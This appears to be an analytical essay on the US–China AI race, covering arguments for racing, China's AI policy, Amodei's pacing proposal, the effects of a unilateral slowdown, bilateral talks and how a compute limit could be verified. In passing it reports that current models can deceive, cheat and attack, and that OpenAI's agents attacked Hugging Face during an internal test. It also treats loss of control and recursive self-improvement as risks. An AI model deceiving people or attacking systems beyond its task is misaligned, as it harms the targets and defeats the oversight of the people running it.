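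In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject what they identify as a central assumption of people who favour racing, that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that these people overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. They reason that the assumption that makes superintelligence so attractive, that it would let one state dominate the others, also makes it dangerous to pursue: rivals have a motive to attack before anyone gets it, its makers could easily lose control of it, and whoever commands it could overthrow their own democracy.

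That argument works best against people who believe a lead could become decisive. Someone who expects a lead to bring only better hacking tools and faster growth can reply that the winner faces no such dangers. But that person also has less reason to fear coming second, and so less reason to accept risks to move faster.

### Is China in the same race?

Chinese government documents focus mostly on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set out the "AI+" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its target is for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI+ across the whole economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. China would need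 these breakthroughs both for wide adoption and for trying to reach the frontier.

The heads of Chinese laboratories sound more like their American competitors. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and the final aim was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Founders have reason to talk this way because it attracts researchers and investors. Expectations inside the laboratories are more modest. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

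Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing to build superintelligence. He says that American companies and politicians resist regulation and win support by claiming there is a race, and that acting on this claim could create one. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET disagree. They see Chinese research programmes, including a large project in Wuhan that connects AI to the life of the city, as a deliberate search for general AI by a different route from large language models.

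Both sides have real evidence: the Chinese state's spending and targets fit a drive for adoption, while the founders' stated aims fit a drive for general AI. A state-led race would probably require pooling the country's scarce chips for one huge training effort, and there is no public sign of a Chinese government project to do that.

Beijing could start a race later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government invested heavily and imposed few rules until early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. It then loosened the rules to help the economy. The fourth period began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and its direction is hard to predict. A government that changed course three times in eight years could do so again after a frightening American breakthrough. But it can change its priorities much faster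 than its supply of chips, so that supply is a better guide than speeches to what China could do within the next year or two.

If Beijing mainly wants AI used widely across its economy, an American slowdown at the frontier would help it less than many people in Washington fear. China would keep putting good models into factories and offices whether or not the United States slowed down.

### Full speed

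The Trump administration wants to keep the lead by not slowing down. In September 2026 Trump called the demands for government action part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already gone further in *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

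The case for full speed is good if loss of control is very unlikely, because slowing down would delay new medicines and economic growth and give a rival time to catch up, while barely reducing the risk. The case is much weaker if the danger is real, because a lead doesn't prevent accidents unless someone uses it to improve safety.

Some safety rules would also barely slow a country down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* examines the rules that American campaigners have asked for. Large companies would have to disclose what they forbid their models to do, publish a safety policy, test for dangerous abilities, report serious findings to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers. If following these rules used 2% of a laboratory's compute, the lead would shrink by about three days, according to the formula that converts compute into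 months, with growth by a factor of 13 a year. Rules that slow laboratories so little would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, so this example counters only the claim that any regulation would slow America too much.

### A large lead used for pacing

Amodei instead wants to use the lead to give researchers more time to make AI safer. In his September essay, he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on this work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

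His plan has three steps: companies admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, he wants export controls and measures against model theft and distillation to keep China behind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

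The coalition of democracies would at first restrain only a few American companies, since no other democracy has a frontier laboratory. Its other members would contribute the supply chain, above all ASML's machines and the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Amodei expects that some of the coordination will need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

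By November, Amodei had made a more specific proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Slowing all American laboratories equally would also protect the companies now in the lead, including his own.

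If China keeps its present speed and American laboratories slow to half of theirs, a nine-month lead lasts 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. The time gained cannot exceed the length of the lead, and Amodei wants a year or two. For the plan to work, either the lead must be longer or China must slow down as well.

Getting ahead first and slowing down later also requires someone to decide when the lead is long enough. Qian asked people in Washington how large it should be, and none gave her a clear figure. She infers from American policies that the answer is always "the larger, the better". She thinks that people look at China's engineers, power stations, data and factories and get a general feeling that it is winning, although none of these would let it overtake the United States at the frontier during a slowdown.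 If no lead is ever considered long enough, "get ahead first" could be used indefinitely as an argument against regulation.

A threshold fixed in advance would partly answer this objection. For example, American companies could slow down while the measured lag is above nine months and speed up when it drops below six. The rule would have to average the lag over several months, because a single release, such as Kimi K3, can cut it by months in one day. Even then, a president who felt threatened could drop the rule, which is Qian's deeper point about anxiety.

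Other critics accept the need to slow down but object to the coalition. The Toda Peace Institute says that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for rules that cover more than a group of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He would start from what both sides stand to lose. His advice is easier to follow because it requires only a change of tone, while a UN process that includes every government would be slow.

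### Slowing down alone

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down without any agreement. It compared fast following to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind another. If the rider in front slows, the one behind loses some of that help.

Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, would greatly reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. By the compute formula, halving the American advantage would shorten the lead by about three months.

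A simple calculation, not ChinaTalk's own, shows how much depends on drafting. It again assumes an initial nine-month lead and American laboratories working at half speed.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | How long the lead lasts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 9 months |
| Half | 36 months | 18 months |
| All | It does not run out | No limit |

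If the share is one half, America's current lead could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Nobody has measured that share, but rough estimates of what distillation saves suggest it is substantial.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies hold finished models longer for testing. If American laboratories waited six more months before each release, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. The effect would be largest in programming, where Chinese laboratories appear to copy most. American companies would lose some income, though ChinaTalk does not expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

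Delaying a model's release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a release delay would not have stopped them. A delay would also extend the period when only a few executives and officials have access to the best systems, which is when a small group could most easily abuse them. Delaying release makes sense as a way to test products before the public gets them, but it does much less to prevent the accidents that worry Amodei.

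A slowdown would have some support in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The post also sets out the game theory behind the usual view that a one-sided slowdown does not work. That reasoning is correct for a rival whose speed does not depend on the leader's, but it fits Chinese laboratories less well the more they rely on American models to keep up.

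### A negotiated limit

As an alternative to Amodei's coalition, Max Tegmark proposed in 2024 that the United States and China each forbid their own companies to build AI unless the companies can show they can control it, while both countries carry on with useful, more specialised systems. Each government would do this to protect itself, so neither would have to trust the other at the start. Together they could then press other countries to follow. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that cooperation serves both powers better than a race.

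Tegmark's plan depends on both governments believing that their own laboratories endanger them. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, though he said it needed watching. The Chinese Communist Party has more to fear than most governments from a system that nobody can control, but it also wants economic growth and has reasons not to stay behind.

Beijing would prefer a ceiling on capability, because the United States, as the leader, would have to stop while China caught up. With a ceiling at the level of today's best American models, the gap could disappear within a year. Washington would prefer a common limit on how fast models improve, because that would preserve its lead.

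Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling trade to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to reduce its dependence on American technology as fast as possible. The threat would probably work better alongside an offer, such as looser chip controls in return for inspections.

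### Beijing's reply and the talks so far

Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It saw the essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

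China's proposals are mainly about access. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα προτείνει νέο παγκόσμιο οργανισμό συνεργασίας για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He also named the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle. Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source AI in a keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to a podcast by the research firm Trivium China. But the podcast's hosts expected Beijing to restrict the export of some Chinese models.

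At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Chinese Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that AI must stay under human control and that states should prevent autonomous weapons that kill without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. But these proposals do not include slowing AI development, and wider access to models and chips would probably speed it up. Later limits would also be impossible to enforce on models already released as open source.

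After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. Washington called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

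In November Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

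VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the summit. The understanding also doesn't define what it means for a person to take part in a decision. An officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds takes part in the decisions without really making them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions stay with people.

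Accounts of the speech and the summit mention no formal session of the dialogue. The two governments had already held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, with no second round. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A working incident channel would be useful, because a government that finds foreign agents in its networks needs to know quickly whether it is looking at an attack or an accident. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

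Nothing in these talks limits the pace of AI development. Bessent said that the restrictions on advanced chips would stay, and in Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing wants chips more than anything else from Washington, so by keeping the restrictions, American negotiators would be giving up their best offer.

### What verification would need

Arms control offers a partial model. Under the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements of 1972, each side counted the other's missile silos by satellite, and inspectors only got inside the bases under a later treaty of 1987. Satellites can find a large data centre too, but they cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Two governments that wanted to check a limit on AI would have to do several things:

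1. **Count the chips.** Only a few companies make advanced chips and the memory for them, so their records would give a starting total. Smuggling and old stocks make it uncertain. The difference between ChinaTalk's low and high estimates for China is larger than all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.
2. **Find them.** A site with 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 megawatts and is hard to hide. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips, and a site of that size looks like any other data centre.
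3. **Check what they do.** Developers could keep records of a training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run needs very fast ones.
4. **Account for better software.** If software efficiency grows 3.25-fold a year and total effective compute 13-fold, a freeze on chips still leaves progress at almost half its former speed. A freeze would also slow software research, which needs experiments, but probably not stop it.
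5. **Notice cheating in time.** When the gap is only seven months, a country that cheats unnoticed for half a year could close most of it. Inspectors would have to find a breach within weeks.

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a laboratory is keeping to the limit could also steal trade secrets or learn how far the other side has got. Knowledge of a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The two countries would therefore want inspections that confirm compliance and reveal little else. They could use measuring equipment that both have examined, but neither would easily trust devices inside chips that the other had designed.

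Limits on the largest training runs would be the easiest to check, because these runs need huge sites and a great many chips. A ban on letting AI systems do most of a laboratory's research would be much harder to check, because that work can run on the same chips as ordinary programming and looks much the same from outside. Someone would have to sit in the laboratory and read the logs. Anthropic has given evaluators similar access. Under a treaty, Beijing and Washington would each have to accept inspectors the other trusts.
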